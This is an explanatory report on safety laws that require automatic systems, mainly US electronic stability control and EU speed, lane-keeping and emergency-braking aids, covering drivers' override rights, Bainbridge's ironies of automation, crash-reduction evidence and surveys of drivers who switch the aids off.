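# Laws that require automation, and what they did to human skill, liability and the right to override

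## What the law can require of people who work with automatic systems

Many safety laws oblige people to work with an automatic system. They may require a manufacturer to install it, or the person at the controls to keep it switched on or to do what it indicates. These laws now cover cars, airliners, stock exchanges and nuclear reactors, and they leave people very different amounts of discretion. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, lets drivers switch off electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, if the carmaker has provided a switch (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays*, 2007). An airline pilot, by contrast, must follow the collision avoidance system even against an air traffic controller's instruction, under *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, the UK Civil Aviation Authority's text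 of a rule that began in EU law.

Lawmakers have mostly adopted these rules to prevent accidents. Critics worry that people who no longer practise a task may lose the ability to do it, but may still have to do it when the machine fails.

### Fitting, using and obeying

A *duty to fit* is a legal requirement that a vehicle, aircraft, market or plant have an automatic system. It falls on whoever builds or owns the equipment. The duty does not apply to the driver of a new car, who may not know the system is there.

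A *duty to use* is a legal requirement to keep the system on during normal operation. In US aviation law, for example, anyone flying an aircraft with a working collision avoidance system must have it "on and operating", according to CustomsMobile's *14 CFR 91.221*, a web copy of the regulation. That provision does not require anyone to install such a system. *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (1989), a rule from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, required both installation and use in large airliners and some smaller turbine aircraft.

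A *duty to obey* goes further by requiring the person to follow the system's instruction or not interfere with its action. The British pilot facing a collision warning has this duty. A stock trader also has it during an automatic trading halt, although the trader has no practical means of disobeying.

In contrast to all of these, the *override right* is the legal permission and the practical means to switch off, countermand or reverse the system. Permission alone is of little use to someone who has no switch, or no time to reach it. Some systems are also *default-on*, meaning that they come back on at the next start after the user switches them off. The driver of a car with such a system is free to switch it off, but has to do so again on every trip.

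| Case | Duties | Who may override |
|---|---|---|
| Stability control in cars (US) | Fit | The driver, until the next start, if the car has a switch |
| Speed, lane and braking aids in cars (EU) | Fit | The driver, until the next start |
| Automatic altitude control in high-altitude airspace (US) | Fit; use in level cruise | The pilot, for reasons such as turbulence |
| Collision warnings in airliners (UK and EU) | Fit; use; obey | The pilot, if obeying would endanger the aircraft |
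| Trading halts | Fit; use; obey | No trader |
| Reactor safety systems | Fit; use; obey | The operators, once the safety action is complete |

The entries differ in legal force, and the rules for high-altitude airspace combine regulation with guidance. In this airspace, from about 29,000 to 41,000 feet, aircraft fly only 1,000 feet apart vertically. The regulation, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires at least one automatic system that can hold altitude, to within 65 feet for most aircraft in smooth air. The instruction to keep that system engaged in level cruise appears in FAA guidance, *AC 91-85B* (2019), which operators are to build into their crews' training and procedures. For a pilot who wants to fly by hand, the guidance may have the same practical effect as a regulation.

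### What people can lose

"Skill" in these debates covers several abilities, and a law can damage one without affecting the others. Manual control is the ability to work the machine directly, such as steering out of a skid or holding an aircraft level by hand. Monitoring is the ability to notice that the automatic system has failed or is doing the wrong thing. A pilot might fly well by hand and still be slow to notice that the autopilot has disconnected. Deciding when to intervene means judging, often in a few seconds and on little evidence, whether the machine is wrong and whether taking over would improve matters. A duty to obey the system mostly affects this last ability, because the law has made most of the decision in advance.

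People may lack a skill because they lost it when they stopped practising (*skill decay*) or because they trained after the automation arrived and never learned it (*skill never acquired*). Someone who learned to drive with a manual gearbox and then drove automatics for twenty years will probably stall a manual hire car a few times but drive it competently by the afternoon, while someone who has only driven automatics needs lessons. Skill never acquired also takes far longer to show, because it spreads through a profession only as recruits replace veterans.

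*Behavioural adaptation*, a change in how people act because a safety system is present, is easy to confuse with lost skill. The usual definition comes from a 1990 OECD report, quoted in Melman's (2015) review of research on driver assistance: behaviour that may follow a change to the road, the vehicle or its users, and that the people who made the change did not intend. For example, a driver might take a wet bend faster because the car has stability control. That driver may be as skilled as before, but crash figures alone would not show this.

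*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence, as when a driver follows the satnav past a "road closed" sign. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece from July 2026, cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots overlooked problems the automatic system had missed, or acted on its false prompts without cross-checking. It puts the error rate at around 55 per cent in scenarios where the pilots had the information they needed to catch the error. The piece does not describe the experiments, so the figure supports little more than the claim that the effect can be large. Deference is a failure when a person's job is to check the machine, but a pilot who has a duty to obey it is usually complying with that duty by deferring.

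### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how automation undermines the people who supervise it. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She began with the designer who thinks the human operator is unreliable and tries to remove that operator from the system. The designer automates whatever they can specify and leaves the operator the rest, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody has thought much about supporting. Typically, the operator watches the automatic system and, when it fails, either takes over or calls someone more experienced. But the operator used to practise by doing the routine work that the machine now does.

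Manual control is the first skill to suffer when operators mostly watch an automatic system. Experienced operators can move a plant from one setting to another smoothly, with few adjustments. Novices overcorrect, and the output swings around the target. Physical skills fade without use, particularly the sense of how much to adjust and when, so a veteran who has spent years watching may control the plant like a novice. That operator has to take over when something is already wrong with the plant and the job needs more skill than usual. Clumsy control then makes the problem harder to diagnose, because a swinging output could come from a fault in the plant or from a misjudged correction.

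Operators also lose the ability to work out what is wrong and so decide what to do. People recall what they use often, and Bainbridge thought operators could build this sort of knowledge only by acting on the plant and seeing what happened; she expected little of classroom teaching on its own. Someone running a plant by hand also has a mental picture of what the process is doing and where it is heading. The picture takes time to form, so manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift. An operator who is called by an alarm and must act at once has no such picture. Forty years ago, Bainbridge also reported a concern that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, "which later generations of operators cannot be expected to have".

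Bainbridge thought that monitoring an automatic system was close to impossible. Experiments on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can replace the watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. When a computer makes decisions faster than a person can and uses more variables, the operator cannot check those decisions as they are made and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

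Bainbridge argued that automation leaves the operator with a task "which is only possible for someone who is in on-line control", meaning someone who is running the process. She added that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may require the most spending on operator training. Her remedies were a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, if managers found that idea laughable, practice on a simulator, though she admitted that a simulator cannot reproduce faults nobody has foreseen. For failures that develop within seconds, such as those in a pressurised water reactor, she called for reliable automatic response rather than human intervention, whatever the cost. She said nobody should build the plant if engineers could not provide such a response and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

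Bainbridge based this argument on other people's experiments. She did not track operators' skills over the years herself, and some of the studies she cited count against it. In a cockpit simulator, where pilots had many things to attend to, overall control was better with an autopilot, though people did better by hand when they had a single simple loop to control. Pilots dealing with an emergency in the aircraft itself also reported more planning when the autopilot was flying. Automating routine control can evidently free pilots to think about harder problems, at least if they still have the skill to deal with them.

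A later response, *The ironies of human factors* (2025), criticizes the discipline's habit of treating variability in human performance as a problem to eliminate or control. It argues that training, procedures and automation work only because people vary what they do. If that is right, people who lose practice become less able to take over in an emergency and to make the small adjustments that keep a system running on ordinary days.

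Bainbridge wrote about designers and managers and hardly mentioned the law, but the kind of legal duty matters a good deal to her remedy, which is practice at manual control. She knew of one automated plant where the operators switched to manual on the night shift unless management was present. This gave them practice, and it would have been legal under a duty only to fit the automation but illegal under a strict duty to use it.

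### Separating the law from the machine

People can lose practice in the same way without a law that requires automation. Automation often spreads because customers want it or because it saves money, and the legal requirement comes afterwards. Any decline in skill before then may have little to do with the law.

Stability control shows how much of a technology's effect can occur without a mandate. Manufacturers had already installed it in about 29 per cent of model year 2006 light vehicles sold in the United States, and they planned to reach 71 per cent by model year 2011. NHTSA estimated that stability control would save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year once every light vehicle had it. The agency credited the mandate with 1,547 to 2,534 of those, a little over a quarter, because it expected manufacturers to equip most vehicles anyway. If the technology has made drivers worse at catching a skid,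 then on these figures most of that harm would also have happened without the mandate. The split is rough, because Congress had ordered NHTSA in 2005 to write a rule on rollovers, and some of the manufacturers' "voluntary" plans may have anticipated it.

Comparing people before and after a mandate gives weak evidence of its effect, because the technology was spreading over the same years. A better method is to follow both a group that the law forced to change and a group that had already changed. This was possible in US trucking when the government required electronic logging devices, which record how long a driver has been at the wheel. Many large carriers already had the devices, so the mandate affected small ones most. In *Did the Electronic Logging Device Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2019) compared the change in accidents at small carriers with the change at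 large ones, a method economists call difference-in-differences. Anything that affected all trucks alike, such as a bad winter, cancels out.

Under the mandate, drivers complied more with the limits on working hours, especially those at small carriers. Accidents at small carriers did not fall relative to those at large ones, and may have risen. Drivers at small carriers also appear to have sped more often, which Scott and colleagues attribute to the productivity they lost under the mandate. According to *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*, a summary of the same work from Walton College, a business school, research links fatal truck crashes much more strongly to unsafe driving than to fatigue, so the better compliance may not have been worth the extra speeding. The study's design gives fairly good reason to attribute this behavioural adaptation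 to the mandate, provided that small and large carriers would otherwise have followed parallel trends. The study is a good example of method, but it offers little evidence about skill, because a logging device only records and takes no task away from the driver.

A researcher could study how a duty to obey automation affects skill by comparing pilots who use the same collision avoidance equipment under different duties. British pilots must follow the warning, whereas the American regulation in eCFR's *Compliance with ATC clearances and instructions* only permits them to leave a controller's clearance to do so, and the FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024) adds that crews are "advised to comply". If pilots from the two countries judged traffic conflicts equally well with the equipment off, it would be hard to attribute any weakness they shared to the duty to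 obey. The comparison would also have to allow for differences in airlines' training.

Timing also helps, because a decline in skill that began well before anyone expected a mandate must have another cause. But someone must have measured the skill before the law took effect, and if the law requires the system in every new vehicle, there are gradually fewer people without it to compare against. A study that ends too soon, say two years after a mandate, might detect skill loss among working pilots but would miss almost all the recruits who never learned the skill.

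The law's own effect on skill should be easiest to find where the law stops people from practising a skill they would otherwise have kept practising. A law that requires automation to be installed but lets people switch it off mostly speeds up a change that was already under way, or extends it to the last holdouts. A law that requires people to use the automation can prevent pilots from flying by hand even when they want to.

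## Stability control in cars and the off switch regulators allowed

Electronic stability control reached American buyers in 1997 on luxury cars such as Mercedes-Benzes and BMWs. Since September 2011, manufacturers have had to fit it to nearly every new car, van and light truck sold in the United States. Many drivers do not know their vehicles have it.

### How the system corrects a skid

Most people have only ever driven in the "linear range", where the car turns in proportion to the steering wheel, almost without delay. On a dry road, an ordinary car leaves that range at a sideways acceleration of about half that of gravity. The car may then turn more sharply than the driver expects, or hardly turn at all, and it may respond late. NHTSA reasoned that drivers who panic at this point are likely to lose control, because the steering movements they know are wrong for these conditions.

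A car with stability control has sensors for steering wheel angle, speed, sideways acceleration and yaw rate, which is how fast the car is rotating when seen from above. From the speed and sideways acceleration, the computer calculates the radius of the car's path (speed squared divided by acceleration) and the yaw rate the car should have on that path (acceleration divided by speed). It compares this yaw rate with the measured one, and uses the steering wheel angle to judge where the driver wants to go.

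Suppose a driver enters a left-hand bend at 20 metres per second, about 45 mph, with a sideways acceleration of 5 metres per second squared, just over half a g. The curve has a radius of 80 metres, so the car should be rotating at about 14 degrees per second, but the sensor reads 25. The rear tyres have begun to slide outwards, and the car will soon be sideways across the road. The computer briefly applies the right front brake, which pulls the nose back to the right and slows the rotation. It also cuts engine power and, if necessary, brakes other wheels, keeping the braking uneven. If the front tyres slide instead, the car rotates too slowly and ploughs straight on, so the computer brakes the left rear wheel to turn it into the bend. In both cases the driver only has to keep steering in the intended direction.

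Without stability control, a driver has to stop a spin by countersteering, briefly turning the wheel away from the intended direction. A highly skilled driver can often do this, but NHTSA thought that average drivers in a panic probably would not. Even experts have little except the steering to work with, and steering becomes much less effective at turning the car as the tyres approach the limit of their grip, whereas braking a single wheel still works.

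Stability control cannot create grip, so a car going much too fast for a bend will still leave the road, though it will drift off rather than spin. It also cannot help a drowsy driver who wanders onto the verge. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a US pressure group, pointed out that the system responds to steering, so it cannot compensate for a driver who panics and does not steer at all.

### What the 2007 rule required

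The US rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 126, dates from April 2007 and covers vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (4,536 kg). A rule based only on performance tests would have been hard to write, because manufacturers could have passed almost any single test without stability control, and nobody had developed a repeatable test for ploughing. NHTSA therefore specified equipment as well. The system must be able to brake each of the four wheels separately, measure yaw rate, monitor the steering and reduce engine power, and it must work at all forward speeds above 15 km/h (9.3 mph).

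The test is a violent swerve. The car coasts at 50 mph while a machine turns the steering wheel one way and then the other, pauses, and straightens it, so the driver's skill plays no part. Testers repeat the run with larger and larger steering angles, which would make most cars without stability control spin. One second after the wheel is straight, the yaw rate must be no more than 35 per cent of its peak, and after 1.75 seconds no more than 20 per cent. Because a car that barely responded to its steering could meet both limits, the car must also move at least 1.83 metres (6 feet) sideways within 1.07 seconds of the start of the larger swerves, with a lower figure for the heaviest vehicles.

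NHTSA had proposed that manufacturers fit stability control to 30 per cent of their vehicles in the first year, 60 per cent in the second and 90 per cent in the third. After seeing their production plans, it raised these figures to 55, 75 and 95 per cent, starting in September 2008, with all vehicles to follow from September 2011. Manufacturers also had until September 2011 to meet the requirements for warning lights and switch labels. Many existing systems already passed the swerve test but had the wrong dashboard symbols, and the agency did not want this to delay their installation. It estimated that stability control would cost $111 per vehicle, plus $368 if the vehicle did not already have anti-lock brakes.

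### Why drivers may switch it off

NHTSA allowed an off switch for stability control but did not require one. A manufacturer that provides a switch must label it, and the car must show a yellow warning light while the system is off. The system must also be on by default, except in some four-wheel-drive vehicles with a low-speed off-road mode that turns stability control off, if the driver selects that mode with a mechanical lever that the electronics cannot reset.

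Regulators allowed the off switch partly for practical reasons. The system estimates the car's speed from the speed of its wheels. When the wheels spin in deep snow, it may register a speed high enough to trigger a correction, which makes it harder for the driver to get out. Drivers may also want the system off when using snow chains or driving on a race track.

NHTSA also feared that, without a switch, some drivers annoyed by the system would find their own way to disable it, probably for the life of the car. A switch turns the system off only until the next start, and the systems of the time kept some of their function even when "off". Allowing a temporary override might therefore leave more cars with working stability control than forbidding it. The agency did not estimate how many drivers would disable the system themselves, so this part of its argument rests on a sensible guess.

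Advocates thought the policy too liberal. It accepted that drivers might need to turn the system off briefly in mud, gravel or snow, but opposed letting them do so for "driving enjoyment", and the consumer group Public Citizen agreed. The objections were that someone who switched it off for fun might drive a long way before the next start turned it back on, and that the switch might disable the anti-lock brakes too. Advocates argued that no switch was needed for the few people who race, because they could disable the system by other means. NHTSA also assumed that determined drivers would disable the system, but took this as a reason to allow a switch.

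Advocates also cited a 2005 report from the federal truck safety agency, which recommended that drivers of vehicles over 10,000 pounds should never be able to turn such systems off. NHTSA replied that those vehicles handle very differently and that people who drive for work have different motives from private drivers. Advocates also suggested that nobody would need the switch if stability control could operate together with traction control, which limits wheelspin. NHTSA answered that its rule did not require traction control and that adding it was beyond the scope of the rulemaking. It did not adopt the group's fallback proposal to make drivers hold the switch down for a long time or press it in a set sequence.

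Consumers Union, which tests products for the public, objected to how long the system could stay off. A driver who turns it off to escape a snowdrift may forget about it for the rest of the journey, so the group wanted it to come back on at 25 mph. A car going that fast is no longer stuck. Public Citizen suggested a reminder or another kind of automatic return. NHTSA acknowledged that only sporty driving and racing justified a longer delay, but it feared that an automatic return would lead enthusiasts to disable the system permanently. It expected manufacturers to build an earlier return into most ordinary cars anyway, which the rule allows.

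Consumers Union had suggested a separate track mode for certain sporty models, which might have met this worry without leaving the system off in family cars. NHTSA answered only that its wording already allowed manufacturers to provide a switch that turned the system off completely. The wording also allows manufacturers to overrule the driver. Honda's system, for example, could stay on after the driver pressed the off switch if tyre pressure was low. A driver's right to override therefore depends on the manufacturer, which may leave out the switch or limit what it does.

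### How many crashes it prevents

The safety case for the mandate rests mostly on crash records, which do not include how far each car travelled. Researchers usually fill this gap with a method called *induced exposure*. They count crashes that stability control should not affect, such as those where the car is hit from behind, and use that number as a stand-in for time on the road.

NHTSA's preliminary study of 2004 compared models that had stability control with earlier versions of the same models, using crash data from five states. The older cars had 1,483 single-vehicle crashes and 19,444 crashes involving other vehicles, or 7.6 single-vehicle crashes for every 100 of the others. The newer cars had 699 and 14,090, or 5.0 per 100. The agency attributed this 35 per cent drop in the ratio to stability control.

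For the 2007 rule, NHTSA used data from seven states and a more careful comparison group. The group consisted of vehicles that were stationary or moving very slowly, vehicles hit from behind, and vehicles whose drivers were not at fault in a collision on a dry road. Single-vehicle crashes were 34 per cent lower for cars with stability control (90 per cent confidence bounds of 20 to 46 per cent) and 59 per cent lower for SUVs (47 to 68 per cent). Single-vehicle rollovers fell by even more, 71 per cent for cars and 84 per cent for SUVs. At-fault collisions with other vehicles fell by only 11 per cent for cars and 16 per cent for SUVs.

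In 2007 NHTSA estimated that stability control reduced fatal single-vehicle crashes by 35 per cent for cars and 67 per cent for SUVs, based on only 157 such crashes among cars with the system and 47 among SUVs. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems* (2011) summarised an update with more data, which gave reductions of 55 per cent for cars and 50 per cent for light trucks and vans, a broader category than SUVs. Both sets of figures show a large benefit, but the shift of 20 percentage points for cars suggests that any single estimate should be treated with caution.

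Two researchers at Cranfield University, af Wåhlberg and Dorn, doubt that the benefit is nearly so large. In *The effects of Electronic Stability Control (ESC) on fatal crash rates* (2023), they used data on US fatal crashes from 1991 to 2021 to test whether deaths fell as fast as earlier estimates predicted as the system spread. Fatal crashes of the relevant types had mostly been declining before stability control arrived, and they declined more slowly afterwards. The effect on rollovers was at best two-thirds of previous estimates, and the researchers detected no effect on single-vehicle crashes.

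Their explanation is partly about who bought the cars. Comparing old and new versions of the same model holds the car roughly constant but not the driver, and careful people may have been more willing to pay for safety equipment. Mercedes-Benz and BMW models made up 61 per cent of the cars in NHTSA's preliminary study, so the buyers were not typical. In the 2007 data, cars with stability control had 34 per cent fewer collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and animals. That seems a large reduction for a device that corrects skids, and careful owners might explain it. But the bounds on that figure were 5 and 55 per cent, and SUVs showed no such reduction.

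Self-selection ought to matter less as the system becomes common, so the measured benefit should shrink over time. af Wåhlberg and Dorn (2024), in *Meta-analysis of the safety effect of electronic stability control*, tested this on 57 samples from 23 studies and found only very weak support. Later studies reported smaller benefits, but the decline was less than half a percentage point per year. A reviewer of their paper suggested the opposite pattern, arguing that the first buyers wanted a luxury brand and did not much care about its safety features. The authors replied that most of their data came from years when few cars had the system, so the decline might still appear.

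They also object to induced exposure itself. If stability control makes people drive less carefully, they may have more of the crashes that researchers use as a baseline, which would make the system look more effective than it is. If the newer cars in the 2004 study had had 10 per cent more crashes with other vehicles for this reason, the apparent benefit would have risen from 35 to 41 per cent without any gain in safety.

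This is a fair criticism of the method, but the three samples in the meta-analysis that measured exposure in another way, such as by distance or number of registered vehicles, showed slightly larger benefits. One of them, from Finland, found 62 per cent fewer single-vehicle injury crashes. Af Wåhlberg and Dorn regard that study as not fully comparable because it counted only drivers who were at fault. Three samples are also too few to settle the matter.

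Quoting only the reduction in certain types of crash gives a misleading idea of how much safer electronic stability control (ESC) makes a car. A Canadian study found 41 per cent fewer crashes of the types its researchers judged sensitive to ESC, but only 10 per cent fewer crashes overall. *Effect of ESC on tree and pole impacts* reports that Farmer, an American researcher, found reductions of 41 per cent in single-vehicle crashes and 7 per cent in all crashes.

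The national study has its own weakness, because its results also reflect everything else that changed on American roads over thirty years. More drivers looking at their phones, for example, could have hidden a real benefit. A complete absence of effect is also hard to reconcile with the experimental evidence. In a University of Iowa simulator study that NHTSA cited, 120 people, half of them with stability control, faced a car backing into their lane, a bend that tightened unexpectedly and a sudden gust of wind. Drivers lost control in 50 of 179 runs without the system and in 6 of 179 with it. Careful drivers being more likely to buy cars with the system cannot explain that gap, because the participants were not choosing what to buy. However, a short simulator session cannot show how people drive after years with the system.

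No direct reply to the Cranfield papers seems to have appeared in print. NHTSA returned to the subject in October 2025 with *Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control* (Webb, 2025), which compared 136 models before and after they gained the system, using a national sample of crashes from 2013 to 2015. Vehicles with stability control had a 47.7 per cent lower risk of a single-vehicle crash that began with a rollover. The sample contained only vehicles that had crashed, so the lack of mileage data remains a problem. Webb also adjusted for travel speed, which makes the comparison between vehicles fairer but would conceal any harm from drivers going faster because they had the system. Webb notes that the result measures the effect of stability control in general, not that of the federal standard.

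Stability control very probably prevents many skids and rollovers. The number of lives it saves nationwide is less certain, and NHTSA's estimate of several thousand a year may well be too high.

### Whether drivers take more risks

Anti-lock brakes are a reason to take behavioural adaptation seriously. Like stability control, which developed from them, they adjust what the driver is doing, yet some researchers now think they have no overall effect on safety. Af Wåhlberg and Dorn find it odd that such similar systems have such different results, and complain that nobody has investigated why.

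Most of the direct evidence about stability control comes from drivers' own reports. A Swedish survey questioned 1,000 people whose cars had the system and 1,000 whose cars did not. Respondents said they drove more carelessly when they believed they had it. More than 35 per cent wrongly thought their car had stability control, so they could be taking the extra risk without the protection.

In Canada, researchers telephoned 1,017 owners of recent cars with the system. Only 63 per cent knew they had it. Of those who knew, 90 per cent thought it made the car safer, and 23 per cent, or roughly one in seven of all the owners, said they had noticed lasting changes in how they drove. The researchers concluded that some drivers probably do adapt, but that the crashes the system prevents probably outweigh the extra risk. Both surveys measured what people said about their driving, which may differ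 from how they drive.

NHTSA also observed in 2014 that the system often acts without drivers noticing. A driver who enters a bend too fast and gets round it may therefore conclude that the speed was fine. Consumers Union wanted a light and a sound whenever the system activated, because its engineers had found that such warnings alerted them to slippery roads. Public Citizen thought a warning light might distract drivers or annoy them into switching the system off.

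In NHTSA's simulator research, a flashing light made drivers glance at the dashboard twice instead of once, but did not lead to more crashes. Drivers who heard a sound left the road about twice as often as the others, a difference that was statistically significant for older drivers. The agency neither required nor banned warnings. It mainly considered whether a signal would help during the emergency. For skill, it matters more whether a signal afterwards would teach drivers to slow down next time.

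### Skid control as a skill

The operators in Bainbridge's control rooms lost a skill that their daily work had kept up. Few ordinary motorists, by contrast, skid often enough to become good at handling a skid. According to NHTSA, the average driver's experience is all in the linear range. Most drivers may therefore have had no such skill to lose to stability control, in which case the loss falls mainly on the minority who had learned to countersteer.

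Driver training does not reliably teach it either. Even in Saskatchewan, a Canadian province with plenty of ice, learners get few chances to practise on slippery roads and sometimes none, according to *The Behaviors and Habits of Young Drivers Living in Small Urban Cities*. There is also little baseline for measuring a decline in even basic car control. *Why do drivers become safer over the first three months of driving?* reports that no known studies had tracked how skills such as steering develop through training and the first months of driving alone.

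Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether stability control has made drivers worse at handling a skid without it, so the effect is unknown. Such a test would turn the system off on a wet track and compare how well people who learned to drive with it and people who learned without it caught a skid.

In the closest experiment, *Effects of experience and electronic stability control on low friction collision avoidance* (Markkula, Benderius and colleagues, 2013) tested novice and experienced lorry drivers in a moving simulator. A car overtook them, cut in and braked hard on a road that had become slippery without looking any different, so they had to steer as well as brake to avoid it. The novices crashed more often, mainly because they started steering later. When drivers repeated the manoeuvre and knew what was coming, stability control reliably reduced skidding and loss of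 control, but it was unclear whether it would help as much when they were surprised.

The novices in this experiment were new to heavy lorries, but Markkula and colleagues had not chosen them for having learned with stability control, so the results cannot show how learning with the system affects drivers. They do suggest that a driver's hardest task may come before the skid, when the driver has to realise in time that braking will not be enough, which stability control does not do for them.

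If the mandate itself has weakened drivers' ability to handle skids, the effect is probably greatest among drivers of cheaper cars, because luxury brands adopted stability control first. People are also more likely to learn to drive in cheaper cars.

An off switch would allow both the missing test and practice at correcting a skid in an ordinary car, if the manufacturer had fitted one and it turned the system off completely. NHTSA's stated reasons for allowing the switch included driving in snow, with tire chains and on race tracks, but not practice.

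## Speed, lane and braking aids that drivers switch off

Drivers often do not notice stability control, but the aids that the European Union has since made compulsory are hard to ignore. They sound a warning when the car exceeds the speed limit, or turn the steering wheel when the car drifts towards a lane marking. EU law lets drivers switch them off, and surveys suggest that many do.

### What the EU requires

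The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144*, usually called the General Safety Regulation, requires manufacturers to fit these aids but does not require drivers to use them. Intelligent speed assistance alerts drivers who exceed the speed limit. An emergency lane-keeping system warns drivers who are leaving their lane and can steer the car back. Advanced emergency braking applies the brakes when a collision is likely. Bodyshop Magazine's *Thatcham clarifies new EU vehicle safety regulation* dates the requirement for all three to 7 July 2024, although the EU gave manufacturers two more years to make emergency braking detect pedestrians and cyclists.

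The driver can override each aid in the moment or switch it off for a trip. Manufacturers may choose between a speed warning and a control that tries to hold the car at the limit, according to the European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/...* (2021). In either case the driver must still be able to go faster, by ignoring the warning or, typically, by pressing harder on the accelerator. Drivers can switch off the whole speed system or only the part that warns or slows them. Manufacturers may also provide a button that mutes a single warning.

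Drivers override lane keeping by steering against it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/646* (2021) limits the force this may take to 50 newtons, roughly the weight of five kilograms. Switching the system off must take at least two deliberate actions, such as pressing a button and holding it down. Drivers can also silence the warnings and keep the steering correction.

Drivers must also be able to override emergency braking, in most cars by pressing hard on the accelerator or steering away. Switching the system off takes a sequence of actions, and no single control may turn off emergency braking and lane keeping together.

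All three aids are on by default. As with stability control, letting drivers switch an aid off temporarily may keep annoyed drivers from disabling it for good. Because the aid comes back on automatically, it also protects the next person to drive a shared or hired car. Speed assistance may stay off until someone opens the driver's door, so a driver who restarts the engine without getting out need not switch it off again.

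### Lane keeping in winter and on country roads

The Commission expected some drivers to switch off lane keeping and wrote the rules partly to discourage this. Drivers may legally cross a dashed line, and a car cannot easily detect whether they mean to. Unnecessary corrections might lead them to turn the system off, so the rules require a warning at dashed lines and a steering correction only at solid ones.

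The required performance also applies only on a straight, flat, dry road with markings in good repair, at a temperature of at least 5 °C. The correction has to work between 70 and 130 km/h. The rules allow a system to perform less well outside these conditions and do not require it to work where there are no markings. A driver in northern Finland may therefore spend months on roads where lane keeping must come back on at every start, though the law does not guarantee that it will work.

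British drivers have had similar problems on narrow roads. A 75-year-old driver told the consumer organisation Which? that her Hyundai corrected her steering when she crossed centre lines to pass parked cars. Hyundai replied that such aids "are present due to legislative requirements", but the UK had not adopted the EU rules, and she received the car at the end of 2023, before the EU deadline for all new cars. The rules also require only a warning at dashed lines, and most centre lines in British towns are dashed, so Hyundai may well have gone further than the law demanded. Most cars sold in the UK use software designed for both the UK and the EU, and the crash-test organisation Euro NCAP awards points for some of these aids, so the aids would probably have spread without the mandate.

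### How speed assistance loses its users

Critics of speed assistance say that cars misread signs and give false warnings, and that after enough of these, drivers stop trusting the system and switch it off.

Misreadings have several causes. The system may use a camera, map data or both, and must work out a new limit within two seconds of passing the sign, but only if the sign is undamaged, uncovered and clearly visible for at least a second, and there is no fog, heavy rain or snow. It need not take account of general limits that change with the weather, so a compliant system may go on displaying 130 km/h on a French motorway in the rain, when the limit is 110. Which? found that systems could also pick up signs on parallel roads, unofficial signs and digital signs.

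Thatcham Research, a British centre that tests cars for insurers, measured how often this happens by driving three cars on real roads. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) reports the results. EU approval measures accuracy by distance, and on that measure the worst car displayed the correct limit for 91.3 per cent of the distance and the best for 98.39 per cent. When Thatcham counted only the points where the limit changed, the worst car was right at 74.3 per cent of them and the best at 90.3 per cent.

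The scores differ because scoring by distance gives more weight to long stretches at a constant limit. Suppose a 20-mile drive includes 20 changes of limit, and the car shows the wrong limit for a third of a mile after five of them. The errors cover less than two miles, so the car scores about 92 per cent by distance but only 75 per cent by event, and the driver has seen five errors in perhaps forty minutes.

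Thatcham wants regulators to test accuracy at these points of change and manufacturers to filter out limits that do not exist in the country. All three cars displayed limits that are not legal in the UK, including 5 mph and 100 mph. Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the car in front. If it takes its speed from such a reading, the car may brake or accelerate sharply.

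The criticism of distance scoring would be convincing even if Thatcham had tested only one car, but the rest of the argument has less support. An error does not always cause a false warning, because if the displayed limit is too high, a speeding driver hears nothing. That may be more dangerous, but it is less likely to annoy anyone. Thatcham tested cars rather than drivers, so its view that most people would not accept 74 per cent accuracy is a judgement. Most of the people who told Which? that they had disabled speed assistance said they felt they did not need it. Some may have come to feel that way after too many errors, while others may have wanted to drive above the limit without warnings.

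### How often people switch the aids off

Which? surveyed 1,561 UK car owners in January 2025 and weighted the results to represent the adult population. It found that 54 per cent said they switched off at least one of five driving aids at least some of the time. That figure includes both drivers who turned an aid off once and those who do so every day.

The German road safety council DVR questioned more than 500 lorry drivers, and the European Transport Safety Council reported the results in *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026). About 59 per cent did not use their aids continuously, but fewer than one in five said they switched them off frequently.

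The largest survey covered 13,374 drivers, whom motoring clubs reached online for a study commissioned by their international federation, the FIA. According to MdynamiX's *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems (ADAS/DCAS)* (2025), 92 per cent of them came from Germany, Austria and Denmark, and they tended to be frequent drivers with an interest in technology. The survey asked only about lane keeping and adaptive cruise control, neither of which the EU requires. Its figures appear to count only drivers who often switch an aid off.

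| Aid | UK car owners, at least sometimes (Which?) | German lorry drivers (ETSC) | Motoring-club survey (MdynamiX) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 42% | 56% | 31% |
| Speed assistance | 46% | 16% | Not asked |
| Emergency braking | 34% | 5% | Not asked |
| Adaptive cruise control | Not reported | 15% | 13% |

The columns are not directly comparable because the surveys asked different people different questions, but lane keeping does badly in every column. Among club members who switched it off, 54 per cent gave unpleasant interventions as a reason and 33 per cent said it was unreliable. They were less satisfied with it on country roads than on motorways, although MdynamiX expects country roads to offer the largest safety gains.

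The mandate did not cause this dislike. The median car in the club survey dated from 2021, before the EU required lane keeping in any car, and MdynamiX found no link between a car's age and its owner's satisfaction. By 2024 manufacturers were fitting lane keeping to more than 80 per cent of new cars in Germany, and the law removed the option of buying a new car without it.

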